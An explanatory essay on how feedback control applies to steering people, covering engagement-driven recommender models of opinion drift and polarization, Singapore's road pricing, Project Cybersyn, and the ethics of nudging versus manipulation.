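# Steering people by feedback, and where nudging becomes manipulation

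## What it means to steer a society by feedback

Feedback is the practice of measuring what a system does and using the measurement to decide how to act on it next. Engineers use it to control room temperature and keep aircraft on course, and it can also be used on people. A city counts the cars on a road, changes the toll and counts again. A social media company records which posts hold a user's attention, changes the selection and records again. Each adjustment can be too small for anyone to notice, but a long series of them can bring a population to a state it would not otherwise have reached. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies feedback loops, explains how they work and how they go wrong, but whether the people inside a loop have grounds for complaint is a question for ethics and law.

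### The parts of a loop

The usual first example of feedback is a household thermostat. In Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat setting rises from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace turns on and heats the room to slightly above 65°F, then shuts off. When the room cools to just below 65°F, the furnace turns on again.

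The *state* is the condition that the loop acts on, here the temperature of the room. A thermometer supplies the *measurement*, and the 65 on the dial is the *target*. The *controller* is the part of the thermostat that compares the two and switches the heat on or off. The heat is the *input*. Anything else that changes the state, such as warmth leaking out through the roof, is a *disturbance*.

*Gain*, the size of the response to a given gap, shows up better in a car's cruise control, which the same chapter works through with numbers. One extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. With the throttle fixed at 6.5 degrees, the car does 65 mph on the flat and 60 on a 1% hill, because nothing in the arrangement registers the loss. Now let a controller set the throttle, in degrees, at ten times the gap between the desired speed *r* and the actual speed *y*.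 With *w* for the grade in percent:

*y* = 10 × 10(*r* − *y*) − 5*w*, which gives *y* = (100*r* − 5*w*) / 101.

With a desired speed of 65 mph, the car now goes 64.36 mph on the flat and 64.31 mph on the hill. It runs slightly slow everywhere, but the hill slows it by only 0.05 mph instead of 5. The controller does this using only a speedometer, with no map of the road or theory of how hills affect cars. Feedback is attractive to anyone who wants to steer a crowd for a similar reason, because they don't need to know why each person acts as they do, as long as they can measure the responses and keep adjusting.

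Strictly speaking, a feedback loop controls only the sensor's reading. Pearson points out that a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire will leave someone in the study cold. The chapter also describes a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep "that reading" below 300 degrees, and whose supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

A social feed has the same parts.

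| Part | Thermostat | Social feed |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature of the room | A user's interests, opinions and habits |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Clicks, likes, replies, time spent |
| Target | Temperature on the dial | As much engagement as possible |
| Controller | Switching logic | Ranking algorithm |
| Input | Heat from the furnace | The posts on the screen and their order |
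| Disturbance | Heat loss, an open window | News, friends, life away from the platform |
| Gain | Heat supplied for a given gap | How far a few reactions change the next selection |

In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), a user's next state and reactions both depend on the user's present state and on what the system recommends. A click therefore reflects both the person and the list they were shown. The system also has a state, its current model of the user, which changes with every reaction. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of another control textbook, defines feedback as this kind of interaction, in which each system influences the other. De Pasquale and colleagues add a third party, the content creators, who watch what draws engagement and produce more of it.

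### How a feed ranks and learns

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. It uses a formula, called a scoring function, to estimate how likely a user is to engage with an item. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the method that dominated the field after 2006. It represents every user and every item as a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, inferred from past behaviour. The score is the sum of the products of matching numbers. With only two numbers, one running from horror to romance and one from comedy to drama, a user at (0.9, 0.2) and a film at (0.8, 0.6) give 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84, while a film at (−0.7, −0.5) gives −0.73. The first film goes near the top of the user's list and the second never appears. Current systems compute the numbers with neural networks and use more information, such as the device or the time of day, but they still score a large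 pool of candidates and show the highest-scoring ones first. Users' reactions then become part of the data used to train the next version of the model.

The platform X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Candidate posts come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a search across the rest of the platform. The model uses the user's record of likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X's description of the code says that the model predicts the probabilities of engagement for each post and that the final score is a weighted combination of them. Outsiders rarely get this much information. When X, then called Twitter, released part of an earlier version in 2023, Messing judged the code highly redacted and incomplete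 in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has 4% and 3%. If likes and replies count equally, the first post scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the second scores higher, 0.34 to 0.20. Someone at the company has to choose those weights, and that choice determines which kinds of behaviour the feed rewards.

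The data are also circular, because a ranking algorithm learns in part from the effects of its own earlier rankings. Users can react only to what the system shows them, so the absence of a click may mean that they disliked the item or that it never appeared. Items at the top attract attention because of their position.

### Corrective and self-reinforcing feedback

Feedback loops differ in how they change a deviation. If the deviation is *d* and each round removes a fraction *g* of it, (1 − *g*) × *d* remains. With *g* at 0.5, a deviation of 4 shrinks to 2 and then to 1. This is corrective feedback, which thermostats and cruise control use. With *g* at −0.5, each round adds to the deviation, so 4 grows to 6 and then to 9. This is self-reinforcing feedback, which makes a loudspeaker squeal when its sound enters the microphone and comes out again louder. Engineers call corrective feedback negative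 and self-reinforcing feedback positive, but neither term means good or bad. Correction that is too strong can also make a deviation grow. With *g* at 2.5, a deviation of 4 becomes −6 and then 9, changing direction each round as it gets larger.

Feeds contain several self-reinforcing loops. A creator whose post gets early clicks rises in the ranking, and so gets more clicks. If the model predicts badly for some group of users, those users see less that interests them and engage less. De Pasquale and colleagues trace how this initial disparity then grows. Feeds also correct themselves to some extent, since a user who tires of a subject stops clicking on it and its score falls.

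Such a loop can change people even when nobody has chosen how they should change. Most recommenders are built to increase engagement, and their designers have not traditionally treated them as controllers. If a user clicks slightly more often on angry political posts than on calm ones, the recommender scores angry posts higher and shows more of them. If seeing more of them makes the user a little angrier about politics, the user becomes more likely to click on the next one, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm affects the user's opinions, but it has no goal for them and doesn't measure them. People's beliefs could therefore shift a long way before anyone running the system had a reason to check.

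The feedback loop in that example makes drift possible, but the size of the drift depends on how much a person's views respond to what they see, and only experiments can measure that.

Other loops do have a target for the person, and then it matters who set it. Jain (2018), in *A Navigational Approach to Health*, proposes an app that would work like satellite navigation for the body. Wearable sensors take measurements, software estimates the user's state of health, and the app guides the user toward a state the user has chosen, rerouting as conditions change. Jain expects that guidance alone will fail and that the app will also need "nudging, incentivizing and inspiring", with subtle ways of checking compliance. Users could have grounds to object to some of these methods even though they chose the goal themselves.

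### Wiener's hopes and warnings

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and named it after the Greek word for a steersman. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) described society as an organization held together by communication, in which circular feedback processes play an important part. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to put much of his energy into applying cybernetics to society, but he declined because he did not expect it to do much for society's ills. He argued that social statistics cover short runs under changing conditions, so figures for the steel industry before the Bessemer process are of little use for the industry after it. He also argued that investigators disturb what they investigate, as when a study of the stock market is likely to upset the market.

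Both objections apply differently to a platform. A company that logs reactions continuously can repeat a trial within days, before conditions have changed much. The operator also changes the feed on purpose and records what happens, so the disturbance that Wiener saw as a problem for social science is now the method.

Wiener's warnings have held up better than his doubts. He listed radio ratings, straw votes and opinion sampling as ways to learn what will make people buy a brand of cigarettes or vote for a candidate. He thought that in small, close communities, the disapproval of neighbours restrains anyone who takes advantage of the rest. Large societies lack that restraint, and he ranked control of the means of communication first among the forces that keep them from regulating themselves. Some of his contemporaries hoped that the benefits of understanding society better would outweigh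 the new science's contribution to the concentration of power. In 1947, Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers, Wiener (1950) argued that one can understand a society only through its messages and means of communication, and that effective control depends on the messages that come back. He also responded to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar whose review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather data on markets and average psychology and work out the state's best move. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take over by itself. He feared the people who might use it "to increase their control over the rest of the human race", and leaders who would govern in the same mechanical spirit without a machine. He thought people had been protected so far because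 machines could not take account of how widely human beings vary. Personalized ranking removes some of that protection because it fits a separate description to each user.

People can also use feedback to try to change the controller's purpose. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) describe dissent in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* as the form of feedback particular to modern democracies. Dissent signals that a law or the design of a system is itself at fault and needs amending. A click doesn't challenge the design in this way. A user who mutes an account gets a different list the next day, but the system keeps the same weights and is still designed to pursue engagement.

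### The question

Three ideas recur in arguments about this kind of steering. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing the money, time or effort each one requires. Manipulation is influence that wrongfully bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Domination is being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control, even if its holder never uses it.

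Using feedback to change someone is not wrong in itself. A piano teacher listens, changes the exercise and listens again, and after some years the pupil may love music she once found dull. A single step is also hard to object to, since moving a post two places up a list is a very slight influence. But the steps add up. If each day's selection of posts closed 0.5% of the remaining distance between a person's current view and some other view, and nothing pulled the person back, 84% of the distance would be gone within a year.

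A series of small, measured influences might be wrong because of its method, if the steps work only because the person does not notice them. It might be wrong because of its intended outcome, if the person would reject that outcome on reflection. The position of whoever runs the feedback loop might also make it wrong, even when every step is harmless and the outcome is good. Some series may wrong nobody, because their effects cancel out or because the person would have changed in the same way without them.

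## How an engagement-driven feed moves the people it learns from

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a feed that learns from a single reader's clicks while the reader learns from the feed. The feed comes from a news aggregator, a service that collects articles from many outlets and picks some for each person. Like the recommender in the example of the angry posts, this one picks articles only to get clicks. The model is simple enough to calculate how far the recommender moves the reader's opinion.

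### One reader, two kinds of article

The reader's opinion on an issue, say immigration, is a number between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully in favour). Every article has a position of either −1 or +1. After each recommendation,

next opinion = α × (prior belief) + β × (current opinion) + γ × (article's position).

The three weights, α, β and γ, add up to 1. α is the weight of the prior belief, which is the reader's opinion at the start, and a larger α pulls the opinion back toward it more strongly. β is the weight of the reader's current opinion, and γ is the weight of the new article. The rule is a version of one that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990.

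The reader clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½ × (opinion × position). At an opinion of +0.30, she opens 65% of the positive articles and 35% of the negative ones. The recommender first shows one article from each side, in random order. After that, it shows the side that has received the higher fraction of clicks, except for a share ε of articles that it takes from the other side in case the reader's taste has changed.

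Take α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15, ε = 0.05 and a prior belief of +0.30. One positive article moves the opinion to 0.045 + 0.21 + 0.15 = 0.405, and a second moves it to about 0.48. A negative article at that point would pull it back to 0.23. The opinion never stops moving, but its average settles, and that average is easy to find. If positive articles dominate, 95% of the feed is at +1 and 5% at −1, so the average position is 1 − 2ε = 0.90. Setting the next opinion equal to the current one gives

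settled opinion = (α × prior belief ± γ × (1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ),

with a plus sign if positive articles dominate and a minus sign if negative ones do. The results are (0.045 + 0.135) / 0.30 = +0.60 and (0.045 − 0.135) / 0.30 = −0.30. With articles chosen at random, half from each side, the same reader would settle at +0.15.

The click rule gives click rates of 0.77 in a mostly positive feed, 0.635 in a mostly negative one and 0.50 with random articles.

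A reader who leans in favour can end up with a feed that is 95% against through bad luck at the start. There is about a 13% chance that she skips the first positive article and clicks on the first negative one, which puts the negative side ahead. The recommender then shows mostly negative articles, her opinion falls below zero, and she begins to click more on negative articles, so her clicks now support the recommender's choice. Early leads don't always last. In one of the simulations by Rossi and colleagues, the negative side led at first and the positive side took over. But either side can keep its lead when the reader's prior belief is anywhere between −0.90 and +0.90. With a heavier anchor (α = 0.25 and γ = 0.05), only readers within 0.18 of neutral could go either way.

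### Where the extra clicks come from

The mostly positive feed gets 0.27 more clicks per article than the random one. Some of that gain is ordinary good service, since a reader who leans in favour gets more of what she likes. If her opinion stayed at +0.15, where random articles would leave it, the 95% positive feed would get 0.5675 clicks per article. Matching her taste therefore accounts for 0.0675 of the gain, and the remaining 0.2025, three quarters of it, comes from the feed moving her opinion. With her opinion held at the same point, the mostly negative feed would get 0.0675 fewer clicks per article than the random one, so its whole gain comes from changing her mind.

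A reader with stronger opinions clicks more reliably, so the feed gains from moving her. Rossi and colleagues also ran the model for a neutral reader with 116 combinations of weights. The average click rate rose from 0.5 when articles had no influence to 0.9 when the reader's prior belief had none, so the feed collects more clicks from readers who are easier to move.

They then connect the two effects directly. Let *D* be the opinion distortion, meaning the settled opinion minus the opinion under random articles. Then

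click gain = ½ × (α/γ) × (prior belief) × *D* + ½ × ((α + γ)/γ) × *D*².

For this reader the gain is 0.15*D* + *D*², which equals 0.27 when *D* = 0.45. The exploration share ε does not appear in the equation, so a designer who changes ε moves the reader along this curve but cannot get the same clicks with less distortion.

### What more randomness costs

Raising ε is the obvious remedy, and the model puts a price on it.

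| ε | Opinion, mostly positive feed | Click rate | Opinion, mostly negative feed | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.60 | 0.770 | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| 0.10 | +0.55 | 0.720 | −0.25 | 0.600 |
| 0.20 | +0.45 | 0.635 | −0.15 | 0.545 |
| 0.35 | +0.30 | 0.545 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.500 | +0.15 | 0.500 |

Going from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the distortion in the mostly positive feed by a third and the extra clicks by half. The extra clicks fall faster because most of them depend on the square of the distortion. A company paid by the click has little reason to make this change voluntarily.

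The bottom row also shows that a random feed is not neutral. It moves a reader from +0.30 to +0.15, because an even mix of extreme articles pulls everyone toward the middle. To keep her at +0.30, the feed would have to be 65% positive. "Distortion" here means distance from where random articles would have left her, but one could reasonably measure it from her own starting point instead. By that measure, the mostly positive feed has moved her 0.30 and the random feed 0.15.

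### Two groups that start out almost the same

De Pasquale and colleagues use an even simpler model to show what the loop can do to a population. Opinions run from 0 to 1. Users above 0.5 get content at 1, and everyone else gets content at 0. Each time users get content, their opinions move a fixed fraction of the way toward it. The population has two groups, one starting between 0.5 and 0.7 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5.

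Suppose two people hold opinions of 0.51 and 0.49, and each step moves them a tenth of the remaining distance to the nearer extreme, 1 or 0. After one step they are at 0.559 and 0.441, and after thirty they are at 0.98 and 0.02. The recommender treated them differently because a threshold lay between their nearly identical starting opinions.

The users go all the way to the ends because nothing pulls them back. Rossi's reader stops partway because she has an anchor. If her α is set to zero and ε stays at 0.05, she too ends up at +0.90 or −0.90, wherever she started. How far a feed can move real people therefore depends largely on whether they have anchors and how strong those anchors are. This comes up again in the discussion of how far small steps can change what a person wants.

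De Pasquale and colleagues also try drawing a share ε of content at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, including draws that happen to agree with the user. At ε = 0.2, a user who stays above 0.5 averages 0.9 instead of going to 1, and one who stays below averages 0.1. They simulated 100 users over 30 steps, 200 times for each setting, and found that engagement and polarization fall together as ε rises. But they measure engagement as opinion multiplied by content, so a user near 0 who sees content at 0 scores almost nothing, however well the two match. The engagement lost to diversity therefore comes from the enthusiastic half of the population. The trade-off is plausible, but these results shouldn't be used to estimate how much engagement is lost for a given drop in polarization.

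They themselves call randomization crude, since a random article often doesn't interest the reader. They would rather require each list to give every viewpoint some minimum exposure, with items near the top counting for more, and then choose the most relevant items that meet the requirement. A reader who likes long interviews might get one with someone who holds an opposing view. This should lose fewer clicks than randomization does, because the article can suit the reader in every respect except its viewpoint.

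A more diverse feed may not be enough to prevent polarization if people then talk to friends who all agree with them. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp et al., 2026) cites earlier modelling in which standard ways of promoting diversity failed to contain polarization. The paper's own recommender takes the social network into account, and in its model a balance of diversity and personalization counteracts the clustering of opinions.

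### Clicks from people who disagree

Both models assume that people click on what they agree with, but there is considerable evidence that in politics they often click on what they disagree with. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* reports that Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz exposed more than 500,000 Americans to political posts on Facebook and found them far more likely to comment on or react to posts that contradicted their beliefs. A summary from the journal that published the work, OBHDP (2024), covers six studies and attributes the effect to outrage, which was stronger when people thought the topic was important.

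*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) reports a similar result for posts about racial justice. Donati and Song advertised the posts to about 135,000 Facebook users. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas, and their comments were overwhelmingly negative, but they left fewer one-click reactions such as likes. Donati and Song then showed posts to about a million other users, with or without two of the comments attached. Opposing comments raised further comments, reactions and shares by roughly 43% and link clicks by 15%, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organization behind the posts by 7.2%. A recommender that treated the extra activity as approval of the posts would have reached the opposite of the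 correct conclusion.

If the click rule is reversed, Rossi's reader, at +0.30, opens 65% of the *negative* articles. The recommender shows her more of them and her opinion falls. Once it is below zero, positive articles begin to earn more clicks, and in time the recommender switches back. This corrective loop keeps returning her to the middle, provided that an article she clicks on in anger still persuades her a little. If it hardens her against its position instead, the feed fills with articles she hates, each of which drives her further away, and the loop is self-reinforcing again. To tell which way the loop runs, one has to know both what people click on and how the content affects them afterwards, which click data don't record.

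Outrage does not always increase engagement either. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, an effect much stronger than that of emotional language. People who share an attack on the other party may well agree with it, so the finding is compatible with the original click rule. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found that hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement with American partisan accounts in 2024, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive right after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that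 negative Facebook posts by news outlets in six countries received less engagement than the outlets' other posts.

Some clicks are weak evidence of a reader's opinion. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) reports an experiment with randomized rankings in which moving an article from the bottom of the list to the top raised its predicted chance of a click from 3.5–7.7% to 9.2–18.9%. Rossi's model shows its reader one article at a time, so it leaves out the advantage that an early lead brings in a ranked feed.

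### What is on offer

In Rossi's model every article is at −1 or +1, so a moderate reader can never see a moderate article, and some of the extremism comes from the supply. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, varied the number of positions content could take in a simulation of 500 users over 1,000 rounds. Their recommender also promotes content that is popular with everyone. When only the two extremes were available, opinions split sharply toward them, and users liked more than 90% of recommendations. Adding a single neutral position reversed the result, because the neutral content went viral and opinions gathered around it. With eleven or more positions, most users got content close to what they already thought, and the distribution of opinions hardly changed.

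Variety did not always prevent polarization, though. With 21 positions and a recommender that stuck closely to past successes, a population that started out mostly neutral became about a third more polarized on the paper's measure. Populations that were already polarized mostly did not become more so. If that holds outside the simulation, a study of a divided country could find little effect from a feed that would have substantially polarized the same country when it was still mostly neutral.

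The distribution of opinions in a population can also stay the same while individual opinions change. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) keeps Rossi's opinion rule but allows articles of any position. If readers have no anchor and the recommender keeps repeating the first article it showed each of them, each reader's opinion ends up at that article's position. If those first articles have the same distribution as the original opinions, so do the final opinions. A survey of the population would then show no change, although the typical reader has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations. Anchors make the change smaller but easier to see. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.70, the typical shift is about 0.7 standard deviations, and the spread of opinions narrows by 29%. To detect this kind of influence, researchers need to follow the same people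 over time.

Putting an opinion on a single scale is a further simplification. Someone may want both more work visas and stricter border checks, and averaging the two would capture neither view. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) extends the problem to many topics and to users who influence one another. Its recommender's objective rewards engagement and penalizes distortion and polarization. Mariano and Frasca also find that a poor choice of objective or parameters can itself produce undesirable opinion dynamics, so adding a penalty does not make a design safe.

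### Whether a headline is enough

Rossi's reader updates her opinion on every article she is offered, including the ones she never opens. This is less strange than it sounds, given how people use news online. *Can AI Debias the News* (2026) cites estimates that users never clicked on 59% of the links shared on Twitter, and that people forwarded about 75% of news links on Facebook without opening them. Headlines can also change opinions, at least about people. In the experiment in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, participants who saw negative headlines about people they had rated as neutral came to dislike those people, whether or not the source was credible. Views on immigration are presumably harder to shift than a neutral first impression. It is also unclear, according to *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on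 behavioural intentions*, whether a headline should be expected to affect what people intend to do.

Rossi and colleagues defend the assumption as cautious, which is only partly right. Their reader takes in every article equally, so any bias in her opinion must come from the feed, and they argue that a reader influenced only by the articles she opened would end up more biased. If unopened articles have no effect but the anchor still pulls on her opinion, then with the same numbers the reader in a mostly positive feed settles near +0.59, almost the same as before. But under random articles she now stays at +0.30, because her choice of what to open offsets the balance of the feed. The feed therefore accounts for about 0.29 of the movement instead of 0.45, and her selectiveness accounts for the rest. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) also models people who decide whether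 to consume what they are offered, and looks for recommendation policies that limit the drift in their opinions.

### What the equations can settle

Rossi's model shows that a recommender that only counts clicks can move a reader's opinions, and benefit from moving them, if the reader is somewhat open to influence and prefers agreement. In the model, the effect depends mainly on the strength of the anchor relative to the article and on the direction of the click response.

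The model doesn't determine the values of its weights, which Rossi and colleagues chose for illustration. With α = 0.29 and γ = 0.01, the distortion is 0.03 instead of 0.45, which nobody would worry about. Evidence for the opinion rule comes largely from people whose views move closer together when they discuss a question, which differs from scrolling past headlines. The model also leaves out friends, other media and events. De Pasquale and colleagues describe their simulations as "intentionally simple" and say that validated models of these systems are scarce.

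More elaborate simulations can make it hard to separate the effect of which posts a feed selects from the effect of how many it shows. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), language models play the users, and every type of recommendation raised polarization, by between 0.05 and 0.12 from a baseline of 0.64. But recommendations also showed the simulated users more posts. The differences shrank when each group had the same number of exposures, so part of the increase came from seeing more posts.

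A platform can't fill the gap from its own click records either. A second reader might have an opinion of +0.60 that never changes, whatever she reads. In a 95% positive feed she clicks on 77% of the articles, the same rate as the first reader after the feed has moved her opinion to +0.60. Apart from the first few articles, their records look alike, even though the feed changed only the first reader's opinion. Remedies designed after launch have the same problem because, as *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) points out, they often rely on data logged by the loop they are supposed to correct. To tell the two readers apart, someone has to change the feed for randomly chosen people and ask them what they think.

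## Controllers that steer a population toward a chosen state

Some governments openly run feedback loops that steer people toward a target, whereas Rossi's recommender has no target for its reader's opinions.

### Road prices in Singapore

Singapore began charging drivers to enter its central business district in 1975, at first with a flat fee. In 1998 it switched to Electronic Road Pricing (ERP), in which gantries at busy points automatically charge each vehicle that passes under them. Under the rule described in the Ministry of Transport's *How ERP works as a speed booster* (2022), the fee at a gantry goes up if traffic there is slower than a target range and comes down if it is faster. The target range is 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on arterial roads.

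The adjustments are small. The Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026) announced an extra S$1 at four locations, for six half-hour periods in all, because traffic had built up there in January. Drivers heading for the city on one expressway between 8:30 and 9:00 paid S$4 instead of S$3. The previous review, announced in the Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 24 November 2025* (2025), lowered fees at six locations for the December school holidays, then raised them by S$1 from January at four locations where speeds had fallen below the range.

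The small step and the wide range of acceptable speeds help keep the loop stable. Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h and each extra dollar adds 3 km/h. Two $1 increases bring the speed to 46, inside the range, and the fee stops changing. With $10 steps, the speed would jump to 70, the next review would reverse the increase, and traffic would drop back to 40. Delay makes such swings more likely, and about two months passed between the January traffic and the March fee, so small steps make sense. The Ministry of Transport reports that speeds have generally improved after increases, though it gives no figures.

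A driver charged a $4 fee knows the amount and what it is for. She can pay it, leave earlier or take another road. ERP changes the price of driving at 8:30 without changing her wish to drive then. It is therefore not a nudge, which would leave the price roughly the same. But the speed at the gantry doesn't show who has given up driving, or how much traffic has moved to roads without a gantry. A reading of 50 km/h might mean that people have spread out their journeys, or that only the well-off still drive at rush hour.

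Chile's Project Cybersyn had a far broader aim. Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government and the British cybernetician Stafford Beer built a telex network to carry production figures from state-run factories to Santiago, where software would flag unusual changes for managers. It is much less obvious what to adjust when a factory's output drops than it is in Singapore, where each stretch of road has one main measurement and one input. The government used the telex network to keep supplies moving during a truck owners' strike in October 1972, but the coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out whether the whole loop would work.

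### Adjusting a feed from clicks

A feed designed to reduce polarization faces some of Cybersyn's difficulties. No sensor reads opinions, and nobody knows in advance how far an article will move them. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, propose a recommender that learns this as it goes. Online feedback optimization is a way of improving a running system by making small changes and measuring the response, without a full model of how the system works. Their recommender tries to minimize

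cost = −(expected clicks) + *k* × (polarization cost),

where *k* sets how much polarization matters relative to clicks. Opinions run from −1 to +1. Those between −0.5 and +0.5 cost nothing, and an opinion outside that range costs the square of its distance from the nearer limit, so +0.8 costs 0.09. The recommender repeats four steps:

1. Show each user articles at a fixed position for 60 rounds and record how many they click on.
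2. Estimate each user's opinion from those clicks with a neural network.
3. Compare the change in opinions with the last change in recommendations, and update an estimate of the users' *sensitivity*, meaning how far each opinion moves when a recommendation changes.
4. Calculate which small change in the recommendations would lower the cost, and make it.

The sensitivity estimate includes indirect effects, because an article shown to one user can also change her friends' opinions. Suppose two friends hold opinions of 0.8 and 0.7 and both get articles at 0.9. The recommender estimates that moving the first friend's articles to 0.8 would lower her opinion by 0.03 and her friend's by 0.01. The polarization cost would fall from 0.130 to 0.109. If both friends follow Rossi's click rule, which favours extreme articles, their combined expected clicks would fall by 0.057 per round. The lower polarization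 cost would outweigh the lost clicks with *k* = 3 but not with *k* = 1. If the friends instead prefer articles close to their own opinions, the same change would raise their clicks by 0.011, so it would improve both clicks and polarization.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated users, eight of whom followed Rossi's rule and seven of whom preferred articles near their own opinions. Its polarization cost was about 9.3% lower, and engagement about 1.3% higher, than with a version that ignored the social network. It also did better than Rossi's recommender on both measures, though they acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, since Rossi's shows only extreme articles and doesn't try to reduce polarization. Raising *k* reduced engagement only slightly, which they attribute to the users who liked moderate articles. They would expect a larger drop if everyone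 preferred extreme ones.

Once running, the method needs only clicks, but training its neural networks first requires users to state their actual opinions. In the simulation, training took 375 trials of 100 rounds each, all with random recommendations. That is 37,500 rounds, compared with 25,000 for the run itself. A real platform would have to give people random recommendations for a long time, survey them repeatedly, and then hope that their clicking habits didn't change.

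### How far a controller can push

Even a controller with perfect information can move people only within a limited range of opinions. Rossi's reader, whose prior belief is +0.30, settles at +0.65 if she sees only articles at +1, and at −0.35 if she sees only articles at −1. No mixture of articles can hold her outside that range. With the heavier anchor, the range shrinks to between +0.08 and +0.42. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) derives limits of this kind for a whole network whose members all get the same recommendation, and suggests using them to assess how open a group is to manipulation.

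They also simulated 1,000 networks of 20 users with recommenders that pursued only engagement. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average user ended up 0.5% away from where they would have settled with no recommender, but the largest shift was over 90%. Shifts were much smaller in densely connected networks. These percentages are relative to the user's own opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, so a move from 0.02 to 0.04 would count as 100%, and the extreme cases may be less dramatic than they look.

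Their example of unintended steering is more worrying. Five users with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 share a feed with a radical at 0, who never changes his mind and whom the others ignore. The recommender must recommend one position to all six. A version that can predict how opinions will develop moves the five toward the radical, because a single article can then suit everyone. It scores 57% better in the long run than a simpler version that always recommends the average opinion, and it shifts opinions 24.9% further. This radicalization was a side effect of pursuing engagement with an accurate model of the users.

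### Putting the side effects into the objective

Designers can try to prevent this by penalizing the side effects directly. In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca's recommender minimizes the sum of six terms, added up over an unlimited future. The table applies the terms at one moment to a user with an opinion *x* of 0.6 who gets a recommendation *u* at 0.8. Without recommendations, her opinion would settle at 0.3. Her neighbour in the network gets a recommendation at 0.5. Each term has a weight, here set to 1.

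| Term | Formula | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −*x* × *u* | −0.48 | Rewards recommendations that match the side the user is on |
| Polarization | *x*² | 0.36 | Penalizes opinions far from zero |
| Deviation | (*x* − 0.3)² | 0.09 | Penalizes moving her from where she would have settled |
| Effort | *u*² | 0.64 | Penalizes strong recommendations |
| Mismatch | (*u* − *x*)² | 0.04 | Penalizes recommendations far from her present opinion |
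| Neighbours | (*u* − 0.5)² | 0.09 | Penalizes showing connected users different things |

The total is 0.74. Only engagement lowers the cost, so the design depends on how heavily it counts against the rest. Mariano and Frasca give a condition that is sufficient for a well-behaved design, with each word standing for the weight on that term:

deviation + polarization + mismatch > (engagement + 2 × mismatch)² / (4 × (effort + mismatch)).

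If the weights differ between users or topics, the numerator uses the largest weights and the rest of the formula uses the smallest. When the condition holds, standard control theory guarantees that a best policy exists and that it brings opinions to a steady state. With the four penalty weights at 1, the condition becomes 3 > (engagement + 2)² / 8, which holds when the engagement weight is below √24 − 2, or about 2.9.

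The limit is easiest to understand with a single user whose prior belief is zero. Here *E* is the engagement weight, and the other weights are 1. For any opinion *x*, the recommendation that minimizes the immediate loss is (*E* + 2)/4 times *x*, and the resulting loss is (3 − (*E* + 2)²/8) × *x*². At *E* = 2 the loss is *x*², so more extreme opinions increase it. At *E* = 4 it is −1.5*x*², so the recommender scores better as the user becomes more extreme, despite all the penalties.

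An *E* above 2.9 doesn't necessarily make opinions grow without limit, because the user's anchor keeps pulling her back. If the anchor is as strong as the pull of the recommendations, holding her at *x* takes a constant stream of recommendations at 2*x*, which has a cost of (7 − 2*E*) × *x*². At *E* = 3 this is still positive, so holding her at a more extreme opinion raises the recommender's long-run cost, and her opinion settles. At *E* = 4 it is −*x*², so the recommender can always lower its cost by pushing her further, and no best policy exists. For this user, the cost turns negative when *E* is above 3.5. The limit of 2.9 is lower because it has to work however weak the anchor is.

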